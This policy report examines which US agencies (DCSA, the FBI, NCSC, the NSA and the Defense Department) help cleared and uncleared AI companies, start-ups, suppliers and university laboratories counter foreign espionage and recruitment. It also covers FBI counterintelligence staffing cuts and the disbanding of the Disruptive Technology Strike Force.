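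A company's research staff may be only partly covered. If a recruiter with suspected links to a foreign service contacts a cleared engineer on the government team, the company must tell the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). If the same recruiter approaches an uncleared researcher who trains the models, the company need not report it unless the contact suggests possible espionage, even though the researcher may know far more worth stealing.

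A partly cleared company is still better placed than an uncleared one because it has a security officer who knows how to write a report, a DCSA official to call and at least one executive who can hear classified warnings. If these people take an interest in the whole company, its uncleared parts may benefit informally. That depends on how the company organises itself, and a new security officer with a backlog of clearance paperwork may not have time.

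### Cloud and chip companies, and companies with foreign investors

A large cloud or chip company may put its classified business in a subsidiary with its own managers and security staff. The commercial business then avoids the government's rules but also goes without most of DCSA's support. For counterintelligence purposes the parent counts as uncleared, even though it may design the chips or run the data centres that foreign services most want to penetrate.

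A theft like Linwei Ding's from Google could fall outside the NISPOM rule's reporting requirement. The charges against Ding did not depend on any of the stolen material being classified. If Google had held a clearance only through a separate subsidiary with no part in Ding's work, the rule would not have required Google to report his uploads. The FBI could still have investigated, as it did.

Foreign investment can keep a company out of the programme. A company cannot get a clearance while it is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) that the government considers unacceptable. According to GAO, DCSA asks whether a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters in a way that could expose classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. This depends on more than the size of a shareholding. The power to influence board appointments can be enough,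 even if the investor has never used it.

"Foreign interest" includes any person who is not a citizen or national of the United States, so even a permanent resident who founded and still controls an American start-up counts as one. A large but passive foreign shareholder may cause less difficulty than a small one with a right to appoint directors.

DCSA can often clear a company with a foreign owner once the company has agreed to measures that limit the owner's power. MITRE's industry participants reported that the review and negotiation commonly take 40 weeks or more. During that time, the company does not yet have the standing of a cleared contractor, even though its foreign links make it a more obvious counterintelligence concern.

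### Unclassified defence suppliers and DCSA's wider vetting

A defence supplier with only unclassified work belongs to the defense industrial base but not to the NISP. Even if it makes important parts for a weapon and handles controlled unclassified information every day, it has no DCSA representative and no duty under the NISPOM rule to report suspicious contacts.

Section 847 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 requires the Defense Department to check contractors and subcontractors for foreign control if their contracts exceed $5 million, whether or not the work is classified. Purchases of commercial products and services are generally exempt. DCSA is expanding its Office of Entity Vetting to carry out the requirement, which GAO describes as "not directly linked to the NISP".

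On 7 May, the Defense Department published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) to put the law into contracts. A bidder would have to use DCSA's existing industrial security database to file a form on its foreign interests and give contact details for its beneficial owners, the people or entities that ultimately own or control it. A contracting officer could not award or modify a contract, or exercise an option to extend it, unless the database listed the company as eligible.

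DoD's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2024), an internal instruction, gives DCSA 25 working days to send a report or assessment to the contracting officer and the responsible part of the department. If the department decides that it cannot reduce a risk enough, the company does not get the contract. If it can, the company must agree to specific measures and put them in place within about three months of the award. DCSA then checks each year whether the company is following them.

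The Defense Department estimates that the rule would affect 37,740 entities, 57 percent of them small businesses. The department starts with the 3,774 companies that win such contracts in an average year and assumes two bidders per award and five subcontractors per bidder, so the total is a rough guess. The estimate leaves out commercial purchases because the department cannot predict how many it will decide to include. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule would cover subcontracts at any tier and expand the number of companies under review nearly 20-fold.

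The commercial exemption matters to AI companies because they often sell the government much the same product they sell to everyone else. It does not apply if a designated senior official decides that a contract puts national security at risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. The department has not yet named that official. Contractors' lawyers and trade groups complained that the exemption is unclear, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*. MITRE had already urged the department to explain how the $5 million threshold works, since people were interpreting it differently.

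The rule is also years late, as King & Spalding's *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts* notes that the department originally planned to finish it in 2021. Comments closed on 6 July 2026, and the department must review them before it issues a final version. The law may change before then, because a Senate committee's defence bill would lower the threshold to $500,000, according to Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

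Counterintelligence officers take part in the vetting, but it is not counterintelligence support. In a fact sheet on the expansion, DCSA (2024) planned to increase its counterintelligence office's reviews of companies with foreign links from just over 200 a year to 4,300. The number of analysts would rise from 10 to 80, and the time allowed for a review would fall from 25 days to 12. Each analyst would therefore handle about 54 cases a year instead of a little over 20, which would leave little time to advise the companies as well.

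The analysts study the company as a possible source of risk. They look for ties between its owners and foreign intelligence services to help officials decide whether to do business with it. DCSA also wants to build a shared understanding of threats to the defense industrial base, but it names only defense and intelligence agencies as partners. DCSA's *National Defense Authorization Act, Section 847* tells suppliers to expect "additional scrutiny" and gives them the vetting office's phone number. It does not offer them threat briefings or a way to report suspicious approaches.

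A supplier may still benefit incidentally. If DCSA proposes measures to limit a particular investor's influence, the company can infer which investor worries the government. DCSA will also know that the company exists and who owns it, which could speed up a response if the company later reports an approach. A supplier whose owners raise no concern would probably notice only the form.

### Start-ups, suppliers to AI companies and university laboratories

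A start-up with no federal business answers no to the first three questions and often to the fourth. According to Feith, the government too often notices such companies only after they win a defence contract, happen to meet the right official, suffer an intrusion or discover a problem with an insider. Feith wants the government to recognise when a company crosses a "counterintelligence threshold", but it has no systematic way to do so.

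A start-up could enter the NISP as a subcontractor if a cleared company sponsored it for classified work. Otherwise it needs an agency to sponsor it, and MITRE's participants said that agencies are often unwilling or do not understand how. Either way, the government must first want its product for a classified purpose.

Companies that supply data or staff to an AI developer can be even easier to overlook. Their workers may handle training data, test unreleased models or sit in the developer's offices, so a foreign intelligence service could use them to reach the developer. The developer's clearance, if it has one, does not cover them. Under the NISPOM rule, a company is a subcontractor only if its work requires access to classified information, and a cleared contractor may not request clearances for a subcontractor's employees. A data supplier with no classified work is therefore uncleared,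 even if its customer is cleared. It may also have to go through the new ownership vetting if it works under a large defence subcontract.

The developer can close some of this gap with a contract that requires a supplier to screen its workers and report suspicious approaches. The developer can then pass those reports to the FBI. The supplier's workers have no reason to know that anyone wants such reports unless the developer tells them.

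Universities can hold facility clearances, according to DCSA's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI*. A laboratory that does classified research under one has much the same duties as a cleared company. Other laboratories on the campus are not automatically part of the programme. A computer science group that publishes its work and has no classified contract or grant may never deal with DCSA, even if a cleared laboratory is in the next building.

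Unclassified defence research is partly covered. The Defense Department's vetting instruction applies to research awards above $5 million as well as contracts, and the results go to officials. The department also publishes a list of foreign institutions that it considers a risk for unauthorised technology transfer. The July 2026 edition lists 130 institutions, according to Smith's *DOW Names 130 Foreign Institutions in Updated Tech Transfer Watch List* (2026). Any laboratory can check a proposed collaborator against the list. It is less useful against a visiting researcher who hides an affiliation or a foreign intelligence service that works through an unlisted institution.

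### Services by type of company

The table shows how five of the six counterintelligence support services cover each of these types of company. It omits the sixth, investigation, because the FBI can investigate espionage or trade secret theft at any of them. It also omits anything the presidential memorandum of June 2026 may add. "FBI, if offered" means that the company depends on what its local FBI field office chooses to provide.

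| Type of company | Threat information | Briefings | Named contact | Follow-up of reports | Help with vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared contractor | DCSA, including classified warnings for cleared staff who need them | DCSA, at its discretion | DCSA representative, or a remote centre for lower-risk sites | DCSA assesses reports but need not reply | For staff who need classified access |
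| AI company with a cleared part | As above for the cleared part; uncleared researchers get only unclassified warnings | DCSA for the cleared part; otherwise FBI, if offered | DCSA representative for the cleared part | DCSA for contacts with cleared staff; otherwise FBI, if offered | Only for staff who need classified access |
| Uncleared parent of a cleared cloud or chip subsidiary | Public guidance; FBI, if offered | FBI, if offered | FBI, if offered | FBI, if offered | None |
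| Defence supplier with only unclassified work | Public guidance and cyber programmes for suppliers; FBI, if offered | FBI, if offered | FBI, if offered; DCSA only about ownership | FBI, if offered | None; DCSA vets the company, not its staff |
| Company that foreign control keeps from being cleared | Public guidance; FBI, if offered | FBI, if offered | FBI, if offered | FBI, if offered | None |
| Start-up with no federal business | Public guidance; FBI, if offered | FBI, if offered | FBI, if offered | FBI, if offered | None |
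| Uncleared data or staffing supplier | Public guidance and whatever its customer may share | FBI, if offered | FBI, if offered | FBI, if offered, or through its customer | None |
| University laboratory with no classified work | Public guidance and the list of risky foreign institutions | FBI, if offered | FBI, if offered | FBI, if offered | None |

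## How an uncleared company gets help from the FBI

An uncleared company that suspects foreign spying usually turns first to its local FBI field office. The company does not need a contract, a clearance or an application, and the FBI can investigate what it reports. Any help short of an investigation is up to the office. The company has no assigned agent and no right to a briefing or an answer. By October 2026, many field offices were short of counterintelligence staff.

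### Making the first call

The FBI has 56 field offices and hundreds of smaller branches called resident agencies. Each field office covers a region, so a company with researchers in several cities may have to deal with several offices. A sensible approach is to call the office that covers the place where the suspicious contact happened and ask it to tell the others.

FBI agents work in squads that specialise in particular kinds of case, so a company should ask for counterintelligence by name. Otherwise a caller who mentions a strange email may be sent to a cyber squad, which may focus more on the malware than on the recruiter who sent the email. In some offices the two specialities are closely linked. In Washington, for example, one special agent in charge speaks for a combined counterintelligence and cyber division, according to a June 2026 Justice Department press release.

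A company that has no contact at its FBI field office can call the national tip line, 1-800-CALL-FBI, or fill in the FBI's online tip form. It can report hacking and online fraud to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. These channels serve the whole public and are not suited to long conversations about concerns such as an unusual dinner invitation.

The FBI can do more with a report that states who made contact, when, by what means and what they wanted. The company should keep the original messages and find out whether the same person has approached other employees. It should also name an employee to take the FBI's calls, preferably before anything happens. In its September 2026 cyber strategy, the FBI promises to invest in relationships early so that agents know whom to contact when they have a warning. A start-up whose only published contact is a sales mailbox could easily miss a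 warning.

### Coordinators and membership bodies

Field offices have traditionally had a private sector coordinator, an FBI employee who gets to know local companies and puts them in touch with the right squad. The coordinator is the most useful person to find for a company with no FBI contacts, but usually does not run investigations and works with a whole region's businesses, from banks to food processors.

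The FBI also works through membership organizations. InfraGard connects the FBI with people who own or run critical infrastructure, and offers them education, networking and information about threats. People join as individuals after the FBI vets them, so a company can lose its link to InfraGard when one employee leaves. The Domestic Security Alliance Council, founded in 2005, brings together the FBI and the security chiefs of large companies, so a 30-person AI start-up is unlikely to qualify.

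| Channel | What a company gets | Who can use it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field office | Someone to take a report, and sometimes a meeting or briefing | Any company | Active; the cyber strategy tells every office to build ties with local businesses |
| Private sector coordinator | A contact who can find the right squad | Companies in the region | Confirm with the field office |
| InfraGard | Talks, networking and threat information | Vetted individuals, mainly from critical infrastructure | Active |
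| Domestic Security Alliance Council | Exchange of security information with the FBI and other large firms | Large companies | Confirm with the FBI |
| National Defense Cyber Alliance | Cyber threat information | Cleared defence contractors | Active, but of no use to an uncleared company |
| CISO Academy and Cyber Executive Summits | Meetings with FBI leaders and specialists | Chief information security officers and regional industry leaders | Active; the FBI plans to expand them |

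The 2026 strategy lists InfraGard among the long-standing programmes that the FBI will continue to strengthen. It does not mention the Domestic Security Alliance Council or private sector coordinators, but it covers only cyber threats, so the omission is weak evidence that either has been discontinued. A company should check that both still exist before it builds a security plan around them.

Much of what a company gets from joining one of these bodies is general information, some of it available elsewhere, and membership does not come with a dedicated agent. The greater benefit may be meeting an agent at an InfraGard talk and having a direct number to call six months later.

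### What the FBI says it will do

The FBI made its clearest recent offer to companies in a video released in the spring of 2026. Roman Rozhavsky, the assistant director in charge of its Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, said that the FBI publishes unclassified material for businesses and is willing to meet local companies, take leads and help. Anyone with concerns should contact their local field office. This account comes from Citizen Portal's *FBI official warns of AI-enabled 'virtual recruitment'* (2026), a machine-written summary that misspells Rozhavsky's name. The law firm Steptoe also concluded from the video that federal law enforcement was ready to work with companies.

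Rozhavsky also said that recruiters now set up an online consulting firm and offer someone a few hundred or a few thousand dollars for a paper on a harmless topic. Once the person trusts them, they ask for trade secrets or classified information. AI helps them make the firm look professional and avoid the language mistakes that used to give them away. According to Steptoe's account, other foreign actors use stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies, and accomplices in the United States supply the computers or network connections.

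Part of Rozhavsky's advice is too broad for a technology company to follow literally. He said an unsolicited request for a white paper or consulting work "is usually a foreign intelligence officer or one of their agents". But investors and market research firms routinely send AI researchers such requests, and most are probably genuine. A company that reported every one would overwhelm its FBI field office. It needs a narrower test, such as whether the client refuses to give a name or asks for inside information in a second assignment.

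The FBI has been warning AI companies for years. CyberScoop's *FBI warns of broad AI threats facing tech companies and the public* covered a 2023 press call in which officials said foreign states were recruiting American AI talent with lucrative offers. An official on the call said the FBI had a "productive and ongoing relationship" with AI-related companies, but neither the official nor the article named any of them. Anne Neuberger, then a senior White House official, said the government had also given cybersecurity briefings to leading AI firms. Both statements show contact between the government and the industry, but not how much of it reached smaller firms.

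The FBI's written commitments are firmer for hacking than for recruitment. Under the 2026 strategy, when the FBI finds that a device, network or account is being targeted, it will notify the target directly and help with defence and recovery. It can send cyber specialists within hours of a significant incident. It also plans to share technical signs of an attack automatically, cutting the delay from days to hours and eventually to minutes, although this is for critical infrastructure owners and "trusted private-sector partners".

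The FBI has said that it will tell a researcher if it learns that a foreign service has broken into their email account. Neither account of Rozhavsky's remarks includes a similar promise for a researcher whom a foreign service is befriending in person. This matters because an AI company's staff may know things worth stealing that are not written down.

### Why the service is ad hoc

Unlike DCSA, the FBI has no list of companies it must look after. An agent may take an interest in a company and stay in touch for years, but that is the agent's choice or the office's. If the agent transfers or retires, the company may have to introduce itself again.

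Uncleared companies and the FBI have few obligations to each other. A company can decide that a suspicious approach is too embarrassing or trivial to report, and the FBI can decide that it isn't worth pursuing. The FBI's strategy calls for a "steady, two-way exchange of information" with the private sector but sets no deadline for answering a company and no target for how many companies each office should meet. Cleared contractors aren't guaranteed a reply from DCSA either, but they at least know who received their reports.

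Because uncleared companies have no duty to report, the FBI also has poor data. It publishes no regular equivalent of DCSA's annual threat report for AI companies or for uncleared technology companies as a whole. If an AI company receives five strange consulting offers in a month, it can't look up whether that is normal. It may ask security staff at other companies, or hear from an FBI agent who happens to have seen the same names elsewhere.

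The best figures on AI companies, such as the Google security team member's estimate about honey traps, therefore tend to come from the companies themselves. One company's estimate can't show whether the rest of the industry has the same problem, but a sector report could if enough companies contributed to it.

Personal contacts probably account for much of the difference in service. A large AI company that has hired former FBI staff knows which squad to call and how to describe an incident so that an agent sees why it matters. A founder who has never spoken to the FBI may send the same facts through the online form, where they arrive among tips about every other kind of federal crime. Location also matters, because the strategy leaves each FBI office to build its own relationships, and an office near many AI companies has more reason to learn about model weights than one that spends most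 of its time on border crime.

### Why the FBI may take information and give little back

When the FBI tells a company little in response, it often has a good reason. Classification is one, but an investigating agency would have others even if nothing were classified.

Suppose a company reports that a recruiter has been unusually interested in one of its engineers, and the FBI finds that the engineer has been in touch with the recruiter for a year. If agents tell the company, managers may cut off the engineer's access or start asking questions, and the engineer may delete messages or leave the country. The company's security staff might also be friends with the engineer. The safest course for the FBI may be to thank the company and say nothing more until agents have the evidence they need.

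Secrecy also protects people who have done nothing wrong. Many leads come to nothing, and an employer that hears the FBI is looking at an employee may never trust that person again. The risk is especially serious for employees with family or professional ties to China, who may attract suspicion for ordinary contacts. If a case reaches a grand jury, which decides whether to bring serious federal charges, grand jury secrecy rules further limit what prosecutors and agents can tell the company. And if the same recruiter has approached a rival company, an agent can't give a full account without revealing information about the rival.

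The government may also value learning a foreign service's plans more than making a quick arrest. The Bulwark describes how a group led by David Szady, then an FBI assistant director, changed the bureau's strategy in 2002. The FBI began to block or trap foreign agents before they got into the government or the private sector, as well as hunting those already inside. It may warn a company to block an agent, but to trap one it may let the approach continue and tell as few people as possible. A company could therefore be helping with a successful operation without ever hearing about it.

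The fake consulting firms that Rozhavsky described show both the strength of this approach and its drawback for outsiders. In June 2026, the Justice Department announced that federal authorities had seized 13 domains used by suspected Chinese agents. According to the government's affidavit, the people behind the sites had been building such websites since November 2023. They advertised vague jobs such as "Senior Analyst" on hiring sites including Upwork and Wellfound, used AI-generated photographs and stolen identities, and pressed applicants for "insider" information. They denied that any foreign government was involved.

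After the seizures, the FBI put warning pages on the sites. Neither a company nor a regulator that only inspected cleared contractors could have done that. But the public announcement came more than two and a half years after the scheme began. The press release does not give the date the FBI discovered the scheme, so the delay may have come mostly from the time needed to detect it or mostly from the FBI choosing not to announce it sooner. Either way, a company whose employee answered one of the advertisements in 2024 would have found no public warning from this case.

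The recruiters in that scheme mainly targeted current and former security clearance holders. An AI company can still use the published details to train its staff, because a fake consulting firm could ask for model training methods as easily as for government secrets. The FBI's work commonly helps uncleared companies in this way, because the public learns a good deal about a case once it is over and a company can apply that information to its own circumstances.

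Even when the FBI must keep an investigation secret, an agent can usually confirm that a report arrived, name a contact for new information and say whether the company should preserve evidence. The agent can often also say whether the company can safely act. A company should ask for these things before it dismisses an employee or confronts a suspected recruiter. If it hears nothing, it cannot tell whether the FBI is protecting an investigation or has no one free to read the report.

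### How many people the FBI has for the work

The second possibility has become more likely. Lucas (2026), in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*, reported for NPR in October that the focus of President Trump and the FBI director, Kash Patel, on violent crime and immigration had left other priorities understaffed. Raw Story's *Patel's FBI makes 'terrifying' cuts as agency shifts to Trump midterm vows* (2026) gives the main findings:

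- In many of the 56 field offices, counterintelligence squads had only 50 to 60 percent of their positions filled.
- Several offices had cut the number of these squads in half.
- Heads of field offices were leaving empty counterintelligence posts unfilled and assigning new agents and analysts to violent crime or immigration.

According to NPR's sources, field offices cut counterintelligence work after the bureau's leaders made clear where they wanted resources to go, though Patel had not specifically ordered the cuts. Each office has decided for itself how much to cut, so the effect on any one company is hard to predict.

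The loss of analysts may matter as much as the loss of agents. Patel moved analysts from headquarters to field offices, where many counterintelligence analysts ended up working on violent crime and gangs. NPR's sources said that their absence made it harder to open investigations and understand evidence. Analysts are often the people who notice that a recruiter has used the same photograph or telephone number at two companies. Without them, the FBI is less likely to connect one company's report to others.

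The bureau as a whole has lost more than 1,500 special agents since Trump returned to office in January 2025, two people told NPR, and has over 650 fewer than it had then, which suggests it has replaced about 850. But new agents need years to build the contacts and knowledge of a foreign intelligence service that experienced agents take with them when they leave, and most of the new agents are going to other work.

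The squad figures come from five people who spoke anonymously, and it is not clear how many of the 56 offices they knew at first hand. The FBI does not publish the size of its counterintelligence squads, so outsiders cannot check them. People covering for absent colleagues also have reason to stress the damage. One told NPR, "Threats are growing and we're facing it with less and less".

Other reporting supports this, though. A letter from Rep. Krishnamoorthi's office cites former agents who said that counterintelligence specialists were taking turns on immigration cases and that this gave foreign operatives more freedom to operate. Marcus's *'Patel needs to wake up'* reports similar warnings from former senior agents about the reassignments and a more decentralised FBI. According to Rabinowitz of CNN, Patel fired a dozen agents and staff from CI-12, a counterintelligence unit in Washington,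 because they had worked on the investigation into Trump's handling of classified documents. Some of these accounts may rely on the same circle of former officials, so they may not be fully independent.

Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the FBI and the Justice Department still had skilled people in many important national security posts, but much less expertise behind them. A company that reports a major theft may therefore still get a capable team, while one that requests a briefing or reports a single odd conversation may have to wait. This is an inference, but it fits how most understaffed organisations behave.

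Cyber staffing may hold up better. Under its strategy, the FBI sets a baseline for cyber teams in field offices and plans to distribute specialists by need. A company that faces both a hacking attempt and a suspicious recruiter may therefore get a faster reply about the hacking. It should still press the FBI to look into the recruiter, because blocking the intrusion won't stop someone who has already befriended an engineer.

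### The end of the Disruptive Technology Strike Force

An investigation needs prosecutors as well as agents. In early 2023, the Biden administration created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which brought together the Justice Department and the Commerce Department, which enforces many controls on technology exports. Its purpose, as quoted by Steptoe, was partly to keep critical technology from "being acquired or used by nation-state adversaries". The Strike Force mattered to companies because it gave technology theft cases a group of specialised officials, so those cases did not have to compete for attention with every other kind of national security case. It was not set up to handle companies' requests for help.

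By the end of 2024, the Strike Force had brought charges in 25 criminal cases, about one a month. According to IANS, the New York Times reported on 2 December 2026, citing six people, that the Trump administration had since disbanded it. A White House official responded that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology and research from foreign adversaries. As quoted by IANS, the official did not say whether the Strike Force still exists.

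The Strike Force's closure seems to have attracted little notice. Steptoe, a law firm that advises companies on these matters, wrote in 2026 about the Strike Force's "maturity" and expected technology theft to remain a priority for the Justice Department. The Times's account is more recent and rests on six sources, so it deserves more weight on whether the Strike Force still exists. Steptoe could still be right about the priority, because such cases have continued. Prosecutors won the Ding trial in January 2026 and later charged the former OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device.

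A count of 25 cases is also a poor measure of how well the Strike Force protected companies. It covers cases charged, not convictions, and some may have concerned illegal exports by the companies' own customers or suppliers. A better test would be whether companies' reports now take longer to lead to charges, or lead to them less often, but no public figures show that.

The remaining prosecutors show signs of strain. Raw Story's *'Living legend' chased off in DOJ purge* relayed a report by the news site NOTUS in October 2025 that the Justice Department's National Security Division had a large backlog of espionage cases and high staff turnover. A former employee told NOTUS that they did not know who would handle a major espionage case. *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026) reported in November that the department had since announced a task force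 by that name to keep AI from being manipulated by "bad actors at home or abroad".

### The case for relying on the FBI

There is a reasonable case for leaving uncleared companies with the FBI. It can do what companies most need after a serious theft: search a home, seize a computer, obtain bank records and arrest someone. The FBI's strategy describes the bureau as the only intelligence agency with broad authority over both criminal and national security threats in the country. A company therefore doesn't have to work out, before it asks for help, whether a departing engineer is a thief, a foreign agent or both, a question on which the jury and judge disagreed in Ding's case.

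The FBI has offices in every region and can help a company of any size. It can meet a start-up's founders as soon as a foreign intelligence service shows interest in the company, even if a classified contract is years away.

Uncleared companies also do not have to appoint a facility security officer, allow inspections or write an insider threat plan. At a company with five employees, these tasks could take up much of somebody's week and might produce little except paperwork. Because the FBI does not rate a company's security, managers may find it easier to admit a mistake to an FBI agent than to a DCSA representative, who can help put a company's clearance at risk.

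That advantage has limits because the FBI also enforces the law, and managers may worry that agents who come to look for a spy will notice an export violation. The strategy assures victims of hacking that "the FBI pursues the actor, not the victim", and that agents collect only what they need to investigate the crime. A company with reason to worry would want to involve its lawyers before handing over records.

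Requiring uncleared companies to report suspicious contacts would not necessarily help either. DCSA identified about one incident for every eight reports in fiscal year 2025. If AI companies produced a similar mix, short-staffed FBI squads would have to read about seven unimportant reports for each one that mattered. Voluntary reporting lets companies leave out some of the unimportant reports, but it also lets them withhold incidents they want to keep secret.

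The case is strongest when a crime has already happened and weakest when a company wants to prevent one. Once a rival has learned how a model was trained, an arrest cannot undo that. Prevention depends more on an agent who knows the company, has time to answer vague questions and can pass on warnings early. A half-staffed squad can put off this work more easily than any other.

Some of the gaps are unrelated to the choice between voluntary help and regulation. The FBI is already expanding a programme that puts a specialist in industrial control systems (the computers that run machinery such as power plants) in every field office. The specialist builds up technical knowledge to help victims whose systems an ordinary cyber agent may not understand. A similar post in the few offices with many AI companies nearby would give those companies a named contact without imposing any duty on them. Each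 office would, however, need to keep an agent or analyst in the post rather than move them to other work.

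## Other government help open to uncleared companies

If a company needs more help than its FBI field office can offer, it can try four other federal agencies. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center publishes advice that anyone can use. The NSA and the Defense Department share information about hacking with companies they accept as partners, and the Department of Homeland Security can arrange for some critical infrastructure companies to hear classified warnings. None of the four requires a facility clearance, but the last three have other conditions that a start-up with no government business is unlikely to meet.

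### Bulletins from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center

The center is the only one of the four that deals mainly with foreign spying in all its forms. Congress requires it to reach out to companies and universities about foreign intelligence threats, according to a fact sheet that MeriTalk covered some years ago. The center then named AI as one of five priority technologies for that outreach.

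Other government help consists mostly of short bulletins, each on one kind of threat. Anyone can ask to join the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's mailing list without taking on any obligations. One bulletin from spring 2026 covers weaknesses in commercial electronic locks, and another covers "non-traditional collectors", people who gather information for a foreign government but are not professional spies. In September 2025, the center, US Air Force investigators and Canada's security service warned start-ups that foreign entities use international pitch competitions to acquire technology and skilled people (Canadian Security Intelligence Service, *Canadian and U.S. intelligence partners issue guidance to protect Western tech startups*, 2025).

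The bulletins cover human recruitment in some detail. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Safeguarding Academia* describes a South Korean consulting firm that offered American chip experts more than $300 an hour to work for unspecified clients. The firm was a front for China's army. In another case, a Chinese recruitment centre offered a materials expert at a US government laboratory subsidised housing and $550,000 a year in research funding. The bulletin is written for universities, but an AI company could use both cases in staff training.

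The center's *Resources* page lists no service for checking whether a particular consulting firm is a front, though reading about the $300 offer may make a researcher warier of the next one. The center is also small. Its director at the time, Mike Casey, said in October 2024 that it was concentrating on coordinating other agencies' outreach, according to Federal News Network's *NCSC seeks to expand counterintelligence outreach*.

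It is unclear how much of this work will continue. In 2025, a reorganisation cut the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's leadership from six senior and assistant directors to one acting director, a former official said in Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025). But the Senate confirmed George Street as director that September, and the center now also lists a deputy director and an executive director.

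The center's parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, has kept shrinking. A plan from August 2025 aimed to cut the office's workforce by nearly half. In July 2026 the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced that a fourth round of layoffs was complete, according to MeriTalk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that month that neither Pulte nor the White House had publicly detailed the recent cuts, so outsiders cannot tell how many people the center lost, if any. Officials told Defense One that closing the center would take an act of Congress, but that the administration could still cut it back severely.

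The newest bulletin on the center's list dates from 15 April 2026, before the summer layoffs. The gap since then is weak evidence of decline, because more than six months also passed between the September 2025 bulletin and the next one. Jay Clayton, the new Director of National Intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). That could bring AI companies closer to the center's parent office, or leave Clayton less time to run that office.

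### The Secure Innovation guidance

For a young company, the center's most practical publication is probably Secure Innovation, the start-up guidance it shares with four allied countries. The American documents, dated October 2024, include a quick start guide, travel advice, worked scenarios and help with checking partners and investors. Anyone can download them.

Much of the guidance is about hiring and managing staff. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center suggests that a company confirm applicants' identity, immigration status and work history, and perhaps check their criminal and financial records. The guidance also says managers should know the possible signs of a troubled insider, such as debt or unexplained wealth. They should make it easy to report a concern and tell those involved what came of it. The government does not promise to do the same for a company that reports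 a concern.

The guidance lists national security vetting among the possible checks on staff, but this is only for access to classified information, so most of the start-ups reading the list can't get it. The guidance also recommends an incident plan with contact details for people who could help identify what has happened, such as a web host, an IT support service and an insurer. These might help after a hack but would be little use after a suspicious job offer, so a company should also list its FBI field office.

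A companion set of documents encourages investors to look into a company's other backers before they invest, and to consider writing security requirements into the funding agreement. This advice may change more behaviour than the advice to founders, because founders can ignore government guidance but have to meet the conditions of their funding.

### The NSA's two centres

The NSA created its AI Security Center in 2023. It already had a Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which The Record describes as an unclassified hub where government and private experts exchange information about hacking threats.

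Before the presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the NSA a new task, the agency picked its own AI partners. The Collaboration Center had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies by September 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). Its head at the time, Kristina Walter, wanted a much smaller group of "big frontier companies" in AI, chosen for their effect on national security, but would not name them. The NSA would tell these partners what it knew about foreign states targeting or misusing AI, and the partners could use the information as they wished.

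Another NSA official gave an example of such a partnership. The agency knew that hackers were targeting a particular capability offered by one of the center's partner companies. It bought one of the devices for its own experts to examine, and worked with four industry partners at the same time to reduce the threat. Unlike most other help for uncleared companies, this effort started from what the NSA knew about the attackers, so the company did not have to notice the attack first.

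A company that the NSA has not chosen gets much less. The Collaboration Center offers free services, including one that blocks connections to known malicious web addresses, but they are for the defense industrial base. The AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center after the administration's preferred term for AI, similarly gives its remit as national security systems and the defense industrial base. Other companies can still read what it publishes, such as the guidance on preparing for AI-related incidents that the NSA and other agencies released on 20 October 2026.

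Neither center's public descriptions include help against human recruitment. Walter spoke of disrupting malicious activity "at scale", which fits a hacking campaign better than an attempt to recruit one engineer. The NSA might still learn about a recruitment attempt from intercepted messages, but an AI company could not count on hearing about it through these centers.

Companies with a contact at the NSA should check that the person is still there. Nextgov/FCW's *NSA taps three officials for top cybersecurity positions* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the agency had been through a year of leadership gaps, falling morale and pressure to reduce its workforce. DiMolfetta's *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (2026) reported that the agency was planning at the time to reorganise from October around five mission centres, covering subjects that included AI, China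 and cyber.

### The Defense Department's programme for suppliers

The entry rules for the Defense Department's voluntary programme are public, so a company can check whether it qualifies. The department's Cyber Crime Center runs the programme through a unit called the Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE).

The programme began in 2012 for the approximately 2,650 cleared contractors that could store classified information, and opened to all cleared contractors in 2015. The share of applications from ineligible contractors rose from 10 percent in 2016 to 45 percent in 2022, or about 120 of 266. The department therefore admitted uncleared contractors from April 2024, under the rule *Department of Defense (DoD)’s Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (Federal Register, 2024). It estimated that this added 68,000 eligible companies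 to the 12,000 cleared ones.

According to the DoD Cyber Crime Center, a member must be an active defence contractor or subcontractor and run a computer system that handles controlled unclassified information. An AI developer that sells the department an ordinary commercial product and handles no such information does not qualify, even if its model weights are very valuable. The department says it will refer ineligible applicants to other agencies that work on cybersecurity.

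Members get more individual help than bulletins provide. DCISE sends them threat reports, some based on classified information that officials have edited to a lower classification level. It also analyses malware and takes incident reports around the clock. Vetted researchers look for weaknesses in members' public-facing systems and help to fix them. In ExecutiveGov's *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program*, DCISE's director, Terry Kalka, said that 95 percent of its threat data is unavailable from commercial sources. Kalka was recruiting members at the time, and data that is unavailable elsewhere is not necessarily useful. Kalka also said that DCISE had detected and stopped malicious activity on company networks, but the interview includes no figures.

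In return, members agree to use the data only for defence and not to share it outside the programme. They may also report threats they find, which DCISE passes on without naming the member. Membership is free, but each member needs a digital certificate for encrypted email, which Kalka said costs a few hundred dollars.

Few companies have joined. The department expected about 8,000 members once it opened the programme to uncleared contractors. By May 2026 the programme had 1,300, less than 2 percent of the companies the department thought eligible. It had about 1,000 two years earlier, and stopped admitting new members for part of the time in between. Some companies may not have heard of the programme, and others may already buy similar protection or see little benefit in a relationship with the department's cyber investigators.

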